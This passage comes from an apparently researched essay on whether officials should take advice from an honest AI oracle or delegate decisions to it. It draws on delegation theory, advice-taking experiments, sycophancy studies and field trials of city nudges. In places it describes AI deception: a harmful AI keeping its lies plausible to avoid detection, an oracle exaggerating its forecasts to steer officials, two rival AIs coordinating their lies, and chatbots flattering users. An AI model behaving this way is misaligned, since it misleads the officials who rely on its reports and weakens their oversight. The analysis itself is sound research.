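If the ministry asks for advice instead, the adviser has a reason to exaggerate. When patients will need 30% of the beds, the adviser wants the ministry to reserve 40%, so it would report 40% if the ministry believed it. But the ministry knows this and discounts the number, the adviser anticipates the discount, and the ministry soon learns nothing from exact numbers. Crawford and Sobel proved that when neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains x.

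With b = 0.1, the adviser can tell the ministry only whether patients will need less or more than 30% of the beds. The ministry responds by reserving the midpoint of that range, either 15% or 65%. This is stable because when patients will need exactly 30%, the adviser wants 40%, which is 25 points from either choice, so it has no reason to prefer one message to the other.

With N distinguishable messages, the ministry's expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is what it would lose if the intervals were equally wide. The second is the added loss from their unequal widths, since each interval is 4b wider than the one below it and wide intervals cause large errors. For b = 0.1 and N = 2, the loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from delegation. A ministry with no adviser would reserve half the beds and lose 1/12, or 0.083.

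| Bias b | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap | Best possible advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.3 the adviser's messages are useless, and the ministry does better to reserve half the beds than to let the adviser choose freely. Keeping control is better than full delegation when b is above about 0.289.

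Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a boss does better to delegate to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with the boss's uncertainty. The boss gains by giving up the power to second-guess the subordinate, who then has no reason to be vague.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser that expects a veto can shape its proposals to get past it. But the adviser in the bed example always knows the right answer, so the case against keeping a human in the loop is weaker for a real AI, where a large part of the veto's purpose is to catch mistakes.

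The "cap" column describes a better arrangement than full delegation. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved that, for biases up to 0.5, the best binding rule is to let the adviser choose anything up to 1 − b. With b = 0.1, the AI could reserve up to 90% of the beds. With b = 0.3, it could reserve up to 70%, and the ministry would lose less than by keeping control. The cap also shows that an owner can gain by removing some of the available options. But the ministry has to know the bias to set the cap.

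Ottaviani also considers recipients who do whatever the adviser recommends, which makes advice the same as delegation. Suppose half the recipients are like this, the other half correct for the adviser's bias, and the adviser cannot tell them apart. With a bias of b = 0.1, the adviser exaggerates by 0.2. The recipients who correct for bias subtract the exaggeration and learn the truth, while the others lose 0.04, four times what they would lose if nobody corrected for it. So checking by some ministries would not necessarily protect the others.

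### Advice from an honest oracle

A perfectly honest oracle in this model has b = 0. Asking it for advice is then no worse than letting it decide, so the economists' reason for delegation no longer applies. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of slides for an MIT course, gives the general result that an adviser can reveal everything when it has the same interests as the recipient. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds that advice can also match delegation when the two sides share the same goals but start with different beliefs.

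The oracle does not need to share the ministry's goals if it reports x truthfully, because the ministry can then ignore the oracle's preferences. But truthful statements may not be enough. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes an older family of models in which advisers cannot lie but can withhold information. Such an oracle could accurately describe a plan's benefits without mentioning that the plan would stop measles vaccinations.

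Even when the adviser and the recipient want the same thing, the advice may have no effect. Wolitzky notes that models of this kind always have an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the recipient ignores them. The recipient has no reason to heed uninformative messages, and the adviser has no reason to make them informative while they are being ignored.

A small bias creates only a small pressure to delegate. When the bias b is close to zero, the loss from advice is roughly b/3 and the loss from delegation is b². With b = 0.01, the loss is about 0.0033 from advice and 0.0001 from delegation. The loss from delegation is about 33 times smaller, but both losses are tiny.

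If an oracle is honest, the main reasons left to let it act are speed, bandwidth (the number of decisions people can handle) and execution. Execution matters when people cannot reliably carry out the oracle's recommendations. A dispatcher may mishear a street name, and no team of officials could coordinate ten thousand deliveries that change every minute. Honesty does not reduce these problems, and an honest oracle would report them if asked.

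The ministry also has to find out whether its oracle is honest. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) acknowledges that theories of delegation commonly assume each side knows what the other wants. *Friend or Foe* (2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a designer asks an AI how likely a treatment is to work for different patients, without knowing whether the AI wants to help or to do harm. Both kinds of AI know the truth, and the harmful one has to keep its lies plausible enough to escape detection.

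People will delegate to an AI according to how biased they think it is. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models users who assume that an AI's choices resemble other people's or their own. The more strongly users in the model assume this, the more likely they are to delegate. A minister might let an AI make a decision because she wrongly believes it thinks as she does.

She could also consult a second AI. Wolitzky describes models in which a decision-maker gets the full truth from two biased advisers. She acts on their reports if they agree and otherwise does something both advisers dislike, so each has a reason to be honest as long as the other is. This resembles Shulman's proposal for rival AIs, and it would give the ministry precise advice without delegation. It would fail if the two AIs could coordinate their lies.

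### Authority on paper and in practice

The ministry may keep the final decision and still lose control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss can overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because anything she picked herself might be worse.

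In their model, there is a probability E that the boss learns enough to choose for herself, and a probability e that the subordinate does. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose an official has time to study one proposal in ten, and the AI understands the options 95% of the time. The AI then decides about 86% of cases, although the official signs all of them.

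The same model shows why officials might check a good adviser less. Let B be the boss's gain from her own favourite project, and α the fraction of that gain that she expects from the subordinate's favourite. She gains B(1 − eα) times the size of any small increase in E. This multiplier is 0.6B for a mediocre adviser with e = 0.5 and α = 0.8, but about 0.07B for an excellent one with e = 0.95 and α = 0.98. An official who is neither lazy nor biased can therefore cut back on checking because her time is worth more elsewhere.

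That reasoning depends on its assumptions about how much harm a bad proposal can do. In the main version of the model, the subordinate's favourite project always benefits the boss at least a little. An oracle that very occasionally recommends something disastrous does not fit this assumption, and its disastrous recommendations may be too rare to change anyone's estimate of α much.

Aghion and Tirole identify several other conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including overload and urgency. Company directors who get involved only once the annual report arrives usually have to approve it, because it is too late to do anything else. A ministry during an outbreak is both overloaded and short of time.

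*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI designed to propose the options and frame the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. If the ministry's tool displays three schedules for closing schools, the minister is unlikely to choose a fourth.

Some of the usual reasons for delegation do not apply to AI. Aghion and Tirole argue that a major benefit of giving a subordinate formal authority is that he works harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule him. An AI need not become discouraged when an official rejects its plan, though a person may. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a boss who can give a decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices may suit the boss better, but a person with no authority has less reason to learn about the options. A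 boss who needs that effort is more likely to let the person decide. A ministry that wants its epidemiologists to keep their skills might also let them decide.

*Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) shows that superiors who enjoy making decisions may fail to delegate even when they are poorly informed. A minister who enjoys making decisions will probably resist giving an AI formal authority. She might be less bothered about losing real authority, since she would still sign and announce the orders.

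### Reasons to keep the AI as an adviser

The best-known reply to predictions that agents will replace tools is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler describes very capable AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task. Gwern summarises the report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The ministry could buy one service that forecasts infections, another that designs vaccines and a third that plans ambulance routes. None would need to pursue the ministry's goals as a whole, and a specialist system might well do each job better.

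But a service can be narrow and still act. A routing service that sends ambulances without anyone's approval is an agent, even if it has no information about vaccines. Drexler's model therefore limits what each system tries to achieve, but doesn't necessarily leave a person to decide whether to act on its answers. Somebody could also connect the services with a scaffold, ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and can turn its answers into actions. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* similarly argues that if people develop methods for building safe tools, others could probably use those methods to build dangerous agents. It also quotes Drexler saying that he does not mean to disregard concerns about agents.

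Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

Legal liability could strongly deter organisations from letting an AI act without human approval. A hospital that lets an AI prescribe drugs may be solely liable for bad prescriptions, but it can share the liability with its doctors if they approve every prescription. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep requiring doctors' approval, but little reason to pay for the time doctors need to check, unless courts also ask whether the approval was more than nominal.

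Rare disasters could be costly enough to justify a great deal of checking. Suppose each review costs $200 and reviewers catch one disastrous plan in every 10,000. That comes to $2 million per disaster prevented, which is too much to spend on avoiding a brief ambulance shortage in one suburb but very little to spend on avoiding a contaminated vaccine. Copies of an AI may also all make the same mistake at once, which human dispatchers in a hundred towns are unlikely to do.

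A ministry learns slowly how often rare disasters happen. After 3,000 decisions without one, it could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 decisions without a disaster. Long before then, somebody would probably have pointed out that the reviewers never find anything.

Caution can also favour delegation. Dessein's 2000 working paper, an earlier version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, notes that the benefits of delegation depend partly on how much the boss dislikes risk. In the hospital beds example with b = 0.1, delegation always produces an error of ten points, while advice can leave the ministry 35 points off, so a cautious ministry would delegate. The conclusion changes if the AI is almost always right but occasionally catastrophically wrong, which is closer to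 what people fear from very capable systems.

Some decisions depend on values as well as facts. Suppose the oracle predicts that vaccinating people over seventy first would save 900 people with an average of eight years left to live, while vaccinating nurses and other workers first would save 700 people with an average of thirty. The first plan saves more people, but the second saves more years of life (21,000 against 7,200). Better forecasts cannot settle whether the number of people or the years of life matters more. An agent would need an instruction about this before acting, and whoever wrote it would have decided the most important part.

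The ministry could write down its priorities and delegate the rest. But officials often don't know exactly what they value until they see a particular case, such as the dialysis patients who would lose their care if the city closed. An adviser gives them a chance to notice such cases and reconsider their priorities. On the other hand, ministers most dislike making choices like who gets a vaccine first, because every answer angers somebody, and some might be glad to let an AI decide.

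## Controlled experiments on how far people follow advice

So far, officials have either followed an oracle's answer or refused it. In experiments, most people instead move their own estimate part of the way towards the advice.

### The weight of advice

Psychologists usually study how far people follow advice with a judge–advisor design. A participant, called the judge, makes an estimate alone, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The adviser, like an oracle, has no power over the decision. Because the judge answers twice, researchers can see how far the answer moved.

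The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). Suppose a health official expects the capital to need 400 hospital beds next month. The oracle predicts 600, and she settles on 480. She has raised her estimate by 80 beds out of a possible 200, so her weight of advice is 80/200, or 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the oracle and 1 if she had adopted its number.

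An average weight of 0.4 can result from very different behaviour. Everyone might move 40% of the way towards the advice, or two people in five might adopt it fully while the rest ignore it. The weight also becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate, so researchers often drop those cases.

The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is s²/(s² + a²), where s is the judge's typical error and a is the adviser's. This equals 0.5 when the two are equally accurate. If the official is typically wrong by 150 beds and the oracle by 50, the best weight is 0.9, and an official who moves only 40% of the way toward the oracle's estimate loses much of the benefit of the advice.

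### Findings from before chatbots

In 2000, Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people who receive advice from another person typically move towards it but give too much weight to their own first judgement. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting.

Advice from algorithms produced less consistent results. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion: after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, people became less willing to rely on it, even when it was better than a human. They later found that people resisted less when they kept some control over the final decision. But in 2019 Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) says that professional forecasters showed less of this preference than laypeople and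 were less accurate as a result.

Both findings can be true, since people may prefer an algorithm until they see it fail. That complicates Shulman's hope that a public track record would win people over, because even an excellent forecaster's record contains mistakes.

People may also fail to notice how good an adviser is. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people combining their own forecast with an algorithm's gave little extra weight to whichever was better informed.

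If officials behaved like this, improving an oracle would achieve little. With a fixed weight of 0.4, the official in the example has a typical error of about 92 beds. A perfect oracle would reduce this only to 90, because 60% of her own error would remain. If she gave the imperfect oracle the weight its accuracy justifies, her typical error would be about 47 beds.

### Moving part of the way

Choi and colleagues recruited 400 employees in South Korea who were responsible for investing their own workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then revise their original allocation. A small bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation. About half the participants saw a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and the rest saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, though both models had received the same product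 data. The experiment took place in spring 2024, when these were leading models.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance on average. Including the people who changed nothing, the average weight of advice was 0.41.

Some people might have changed their portfolios even without advice, simply because they had a second chance to think. Randomly assigning people to two different recommendations separates this effect from the effect of the advice. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. It would have been 100% if everyone had copied the AI and 0% if the advice had no effect.

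Choi and colleagues found that the advice changed how much risk people took, but they detected no difference in return relative to risk. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference either.

Overconfidence may explain some of the reluctance to follow the advice. Afterwards, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had offered a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. The people who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But they answered after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

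*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) compared AI and human sources of advice in a game that 69 people played for a university course assignment. Participants acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. The researchers set all the advice beforehand and presented it as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. They calculated the weight on advice in two ways.

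| Source on the label | Weight that best fits all forecasts pooled | Average weight of advice per participant |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's AI ranks first by one measure and last by the other. The pooled figure gives more weight to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast, while the average counts every participant equally. The experiment was too small and its margins of error too wide to show whether people prefer AI advice to human advice. The results suggest that people keep much of their own forecast however the advice is labelled. Even when both AIs gave advice, participants put about 35% of the weight on their own number.

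In some rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code within a time limit. They obtained the advice in 51% of the rounds with a four-character code but in only 25% of those with a ten-character code. Some tried and ran out of time, and 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it. The codes got longer as the game went on, so fatigue may explain part of the drop.

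Liu and Sinchaisri also built a mathematical model in which an adviser that expects people to move only part of the way toward its answer can get the right result by overstating that answer. This is a problem for honest oracles. If the official starts at 400 beds and always moves 40% of the way, an oracle that truthfully predicts 600 leaves her at 480. It would have to say 900 to get her to 600.

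In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser exaggerates because it wants something different from the boss. Here, the adviser has a reason to mislead the official even though they want exactly the same thing. Developers might create this incentive by rewarding an oracle for good decisions, but not by rewarding it for accurate answers.

### Advice in conversation

A chatbot can answer questions and argue its case, which might persuade people to follow its advice further. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a decision about real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Some of the 572 people in the final sample served as human advisers. The rest entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Each of them discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, discussed it with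 another participant, or decided without advice.

People rated the AI far above the human advisers, by nearly a standard deviation for both rationality and trustworthiness. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Anyone who had seen only the ratings would have expected a large effect on donations. The experiment could have missed a modest one.

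The content of the advice probably explains much of this. When advisers named an amount to donate, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When Maier and colleagues had the model make the same decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. As an adviser, however, it affirmed what the person was planning to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers.

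The weight of advice is also harder to interpret when the adviser adjusts its answer to suit the judge, because the measure assumes no such adjustment. Suppose the official tells the oracle that she expects to need 400 beds, and the oracle tactfully says 450 instead of its real estimate of 600. If she accepts 450, her weight of advice is 1, but she has moved less than if she had heard 600 and gone to 480.

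Researchers call this habit of agreeing with users and flattering them sycophancy, and many worry that it will push people towards extremes. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money and sharing money with a stranger. Each participant faced ten of these. They first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a lot of money or very little. Then they either decided immediately, chatted with an ordinary chatbot, or chatted with one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

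Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot still narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the arguments were supportive, and the gap did not change significantly.

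The researchers also asked 249 experts to predict the ordinary chatbot's effect, and 82% expected it to push people further apart. It brought them closer together, and Conlon and Schwardmann think this was because it raised considerations that people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. An adviser can therefore flatter people somewhat and still inform them, though more flattery can cancel the benefit.

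Participants in this experiment found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But few of the decisions involved politics or personal loyalties, where people may want more reassurance, so people might still choose the AI advisers that flatter them most.

### Advice about people's own lives

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what people did after a conversation with an AI. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In their trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

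Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what the advice sessions added. But it still relies on self-reports, and someone who already planned to see a doctor can truthfully say she followed advice to see one.

People also followed advice on serious matters. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. Luettgau and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice. People followed advice slightly more often when the model had information about them (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%). The advice produced no lasting improvement in well-being compared with a chat about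 hobbies.

*Tailored to you* (2026) reports that Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. But in the pension experiment, adding an explanation made no detectable difference. Perhaps a bad reason puts people off more than a good one persuades them. A very capable AI might argue well for a bad plan, and people's reluctance to follow badly justified advice would not protect them then.

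Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that chatbots that had performed well on standard tests did much worse when ordinary people consulted them for medical advice. People often did not know what information to provide, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and users struggled to separate good information from bad. So an official could follow an oracle's answer exactly and still go wrong because she left something out of the question.

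### Dutch citizens and civil servants

Officials usually make decisions about other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments on such decisions in the Netherlands, where ordinary citizens can sit on school boards.

Each participant played a board member who had to decide which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, the participant saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

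Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made the two sources conflict, so the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. They reasoned that automation bias would lead more people to follow the score when it came from an algorithm.

The first experiment, with 605 citizens in February 2020, found no such difference, with 11.5% following the algorithm's score and 11.9% following the consultants'. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. The second experiment, with 904 citizens, gave similar figures of 10.8% and 9.5%.

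This is reassuring about automation bias, but it doesn't show that people judged well. If participants had believed the claim of 95% accuracy, many of them should probably have followed the score. Their choices could reflect healthy scepticism or neglect of good advice.

The second experiment also tested for what the authors call selective adherence, a form of selective uptake in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. The teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% followed the score when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch name and 12.3% when it counted against El Amrani. The raw difference was larger for scores from consultants (6.2% for Dutch names, 12.9% for El Amrani) than for scores from the algorithm (10.6% and 11.6%), but this contrast could be due to chance.

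The evidence for selective adherence is weak. The overall difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned because they predicted the direction of the difference. But the result fits earlier experiments by Green and Chen, in which members of the public relied more on an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

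The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, gave different results. Only 4.8% followed the algorithm's score, while 8.6% followed the consultants' score. Participants were also less likely to follow a low score against El Amrani (5.0%) than against a teacher with a Dutch name (8.3%).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the main reason was the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm and had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks earlier. About a third of the civil servants mentioned it in their answers. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was small and not significant (6.9% against 8.8%).

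Another possible reason is that the civil servants were especially keen to appear unprejudiced because they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government. Professional training might also have helped, though the authors doubt this because trained officials have discriminated in other studies. If the scandal was responsible, officials' willingness to use an oracle could change sharply after one well-publicised failure, even of a different system.

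### Why the results differ

Participants went about 40% of the way towards a recommended pension portfolio, but only about one in ten followed a teacher's score. These results are easier to reconcile given that the savers could compromise and the school boards could not. A board member who gives the score 40% of the weight and the written evaluation 60% may side with the evaluation every time. In a yes-or-no decision, people who partly trust advice may therefore never follow it, and a little more trust can lead them to follow it every time. The ministry can reserve 480 beds as a compromise between 400 and 600, but it must either approve a vaccine or not.

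Conlon and Schwardmann compared objective tasks, which have a right answer, with subjective ones and found no significant difference in how much the chatbot narrowed the gap. In the donation experiment, where no donation was correct, the advice had no detectable effect, probably because the AI mostly went along with what people already wanted.

Being able to check the answer may matter more over time. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made a series of personal finance decisions without learning whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on, although all of it was sound. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's recommendations with one's own opinion. An AI that withheld advice at random times prevented much of this decline, but it tended to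 reduce acceptance among people who did not consider themselves experts.

The self-described experts' growing reluctance is consistent with Gwern's prediction about trusted tools, because these participants had no results on which to base their trust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc give a similar explanation for why automation bias is common in aviation and healthcare but was absent from their experiments. Pilots and doctors have long experience of reliable automation, while most of the Dutch participants knew little about algorithms in government. On this view, officials who saw an oracle's forecasts come true would defer to it more each year. An institution would find it harder to notice that its officials had begun to rely on the oracle too much if nobody could say what the right answer was. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* raises this difficulty about life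 choices and ethical judgements.

Higher stakes do not clearly make people more or less willing to follow advice. Luettgau and colleagues found little relationship between the two, but they did not assign the stakes at random. In the other experiments, people risked little more than a small bonus or a chance at a modest prize.

### Ministers, boards and superhuman advisers

Participants in these experiments decided alone and could usually carry out the decision with a few clicks. A minister has to persuade colleagues, find money and answer to opponents, and the members of a board have to agree. The experiments mainly test whether people recognise good advice. They provide much less evidence about people who recognise it but would lose by following it, and almost none about those who lack the authority or staff to act on it. A group might also check advice more carefully than one person, or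 each member might assume that somebody else had checked it.

The researchers also made sure that participants would see the advice, except in the rounds of the city manager game that required a code. If a ten-character code can put people off, a minister may well never open a 200-page report from an oracle.

None of the advisers in these experiments was superhuman at the task, and people could usually understand why the advice might be right. An oracle far beyond human ability might recommend something that looks wrong to every expert in the ministry. Egocentric discounting suggests that officials would reject much of its best advice. But people in the donation experiment rated the AI as highly trustworthy after about four minutes of conversation, so officials might also trust an oracle long before they had good reason to.

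The experiments are least informative about rare and dangerous mistakes, such as the five harmful recommendations among the ministry's 100. Luettgau and colleagues screened every message and replaced harmful ones before participants saw them, for good ethical reasons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people a reason to doubt the score, but printed that reason in the same table as the score. An official at the ministry would have to find the warning sign herself, perhaps after months of sound advice and with forty other papers on her desk.

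## Field studies and official records of governments and firms receiving advice

Governments and firms that accept advice must still find the staff, money and time to carry it out, and they may need to keep following it for years. Field studies suggest that these practical matters often affect uptake more than the quality of the advice does.

### City governments that tested their own letters

Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services, helped American cities test changes, known as nudges, to the messages they send residents. In one trial, people with overdue traffic fines received either the city's usual letter or a simplified one, at random, and the researchers compared how many in each group paid within three months.

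DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 such trials in 30 cities. Over the year from March 2021, they asked each department whether it had used any of the new messages since its trial. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

Advisers rarely get conditions this favorable. The cities wanted to take part, their own staff helped design the messages, and the messages had cleared legal and political hurdles before the trials began. The changes cost little, and the evidence came from the city's own residents. Some officials still remembered the results years later, correctly in 14 of 15 cases. Misunderstanding therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the low adoption rate, though people who had forgotten the results probably didn't bring them up.

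DellaVigna and colleagues also asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of nudge units, to predict what the cities had done. On average, they predicted an overall adoption rate of 32%, which was close to the actual rate. They were much worse at predicting which messages the cities had adopted.

| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The nudge had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
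| Positive effect, but not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| The city had not sent such a message before | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The city already sent a version of the message | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities adopted proven successes at nearly the same rate as failures, although the experts had expected them to adopt successes about four times as often. Adoption rose somewhat with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but this could be due to chance. By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent a version of the message. Cities dropped two new messages that had each raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

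DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that adopting every beneficial nudge from the trials would have improved the cities' targeted outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points, if the effects had lasted. The nudges that cities did adopt achieved 0.89 points, a third of that. Cities obtained 71% of the possible gain from changes to existing messages but only 13% of the possible gain from new messages.

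### Inertia or cost

DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia. A city that mails a tax notice every year already has a budget, a mailing list and an employee to send it, so improving the wording takes little extra effort. A new notice has none of these once the trial ends. Cities that did not adopt a new message sent nothing at all, rather than an inferior version.

The gap between new and existing messages doesn't seem to come from the unbudgeted cost of paper and postage for new letters, because it was about the same for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send. It persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so it doesn't merely reflect differences between well-run and badly run cities. It also remained when they accounted for the policy area, the size of the effect and the seniority of the staff involved.

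This evidence rules out postage more convincingly than labour, because somebody still has to send the emails, and the researchers' concept of inertia includes short staffing and low priority. When the researchers asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful nudge, the officials ranked support from senior decision-makers first and put reminders and stronger evidence at the bottom. One official explained that when managers don't expect their staff to do evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list".

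If the health ministry is like these cities, it will probably use an oracle's advice on rewording its weekly bulletin, but it may never start the daily text-message service that the oracle predicts would save more lives. The oracle could write the messages and a manual for the service, but somebody would still have to make running it part of an employee's job.

### Mayors who heard the evidence

The American cities often didn't use the evidence they had. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Brazil in which researchers brought evidence to leaders who might not otherwise have seen it. At a 2016 convention for recently elected mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased tax payments, showed the mayors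 a template and gave them a printed summary.

About 38% of the invited mayors attended. When the researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the control group were using some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised this share by about 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points). Since most invited mayors did not attend, inviting 100 of them changed policy in only about four municipalities.

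Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as mayors who could. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences, but the result is some evidence that leaders follow useful advice even without an election to win. Shulman's examples, by contrast, relied heavily on leaders' desire to stay in power.

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. They acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well, because some mayors may have responded to the idea itself or to the reputation of the organisations behind the session.

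In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, could exchange lottery tickets for the results of studies of early childhood programmes. The lottery prize was a trip to the United States. The officials wanted the results enough to give up tickets worth about $36 on average, although the researchers had given them the tickets. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all after seeing a result.

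The Brazilian and American findings are compatible, because learning about a policy can make a leader more likely to adopt it even if the strength of the evidence has little effect on which policies survive. Existing routines may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that, among attending mayors whose municipalities already sent a letter, the session persuaded about 42% to use all three recommended features. The corresponding rate for other changes was about 3%. These estimates are rough, and a different model fits the data about as well.

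### How officials read a study

Officials who want evidence may still misread it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 policymakers, aid-agency staff and researchers recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and how likely each possible effect was, then saw hypothetical study results and estimated again. The researchers randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant had expected.

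As with other advice, how much weight a reader should give a study depends on how uncertain it is compared with her own estimate. If she expects a gain of 3 points, give or take 1, and an equally uncertain study finds 5, she should revise her estimate to 4. If the study's result is uncertain by 2 points instead, she should revise her estimate only to 3.4.

Participants didn't distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results, and they changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. They could end up expecting an effect almost 10% larger than a careful reader who started from the same beliefs would expect. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect was also 31% narrower than it should have been.

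Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to new results. Hjort and colleagues found no general preference for good news among Brazilian officials, so that bias may depend on the setting or on how researchers measure it.

These errors could make an honest oracle misleading. If it predicts that the capital will need 600 hospital beds, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000, officials may plan as though 600 were nearly certain. Vivalt and Coville found that people paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. Officials might likewise pay more attention to an oracle's uncertainty if it reported how often its similar past forecasts were far off.

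### Good advice for firms

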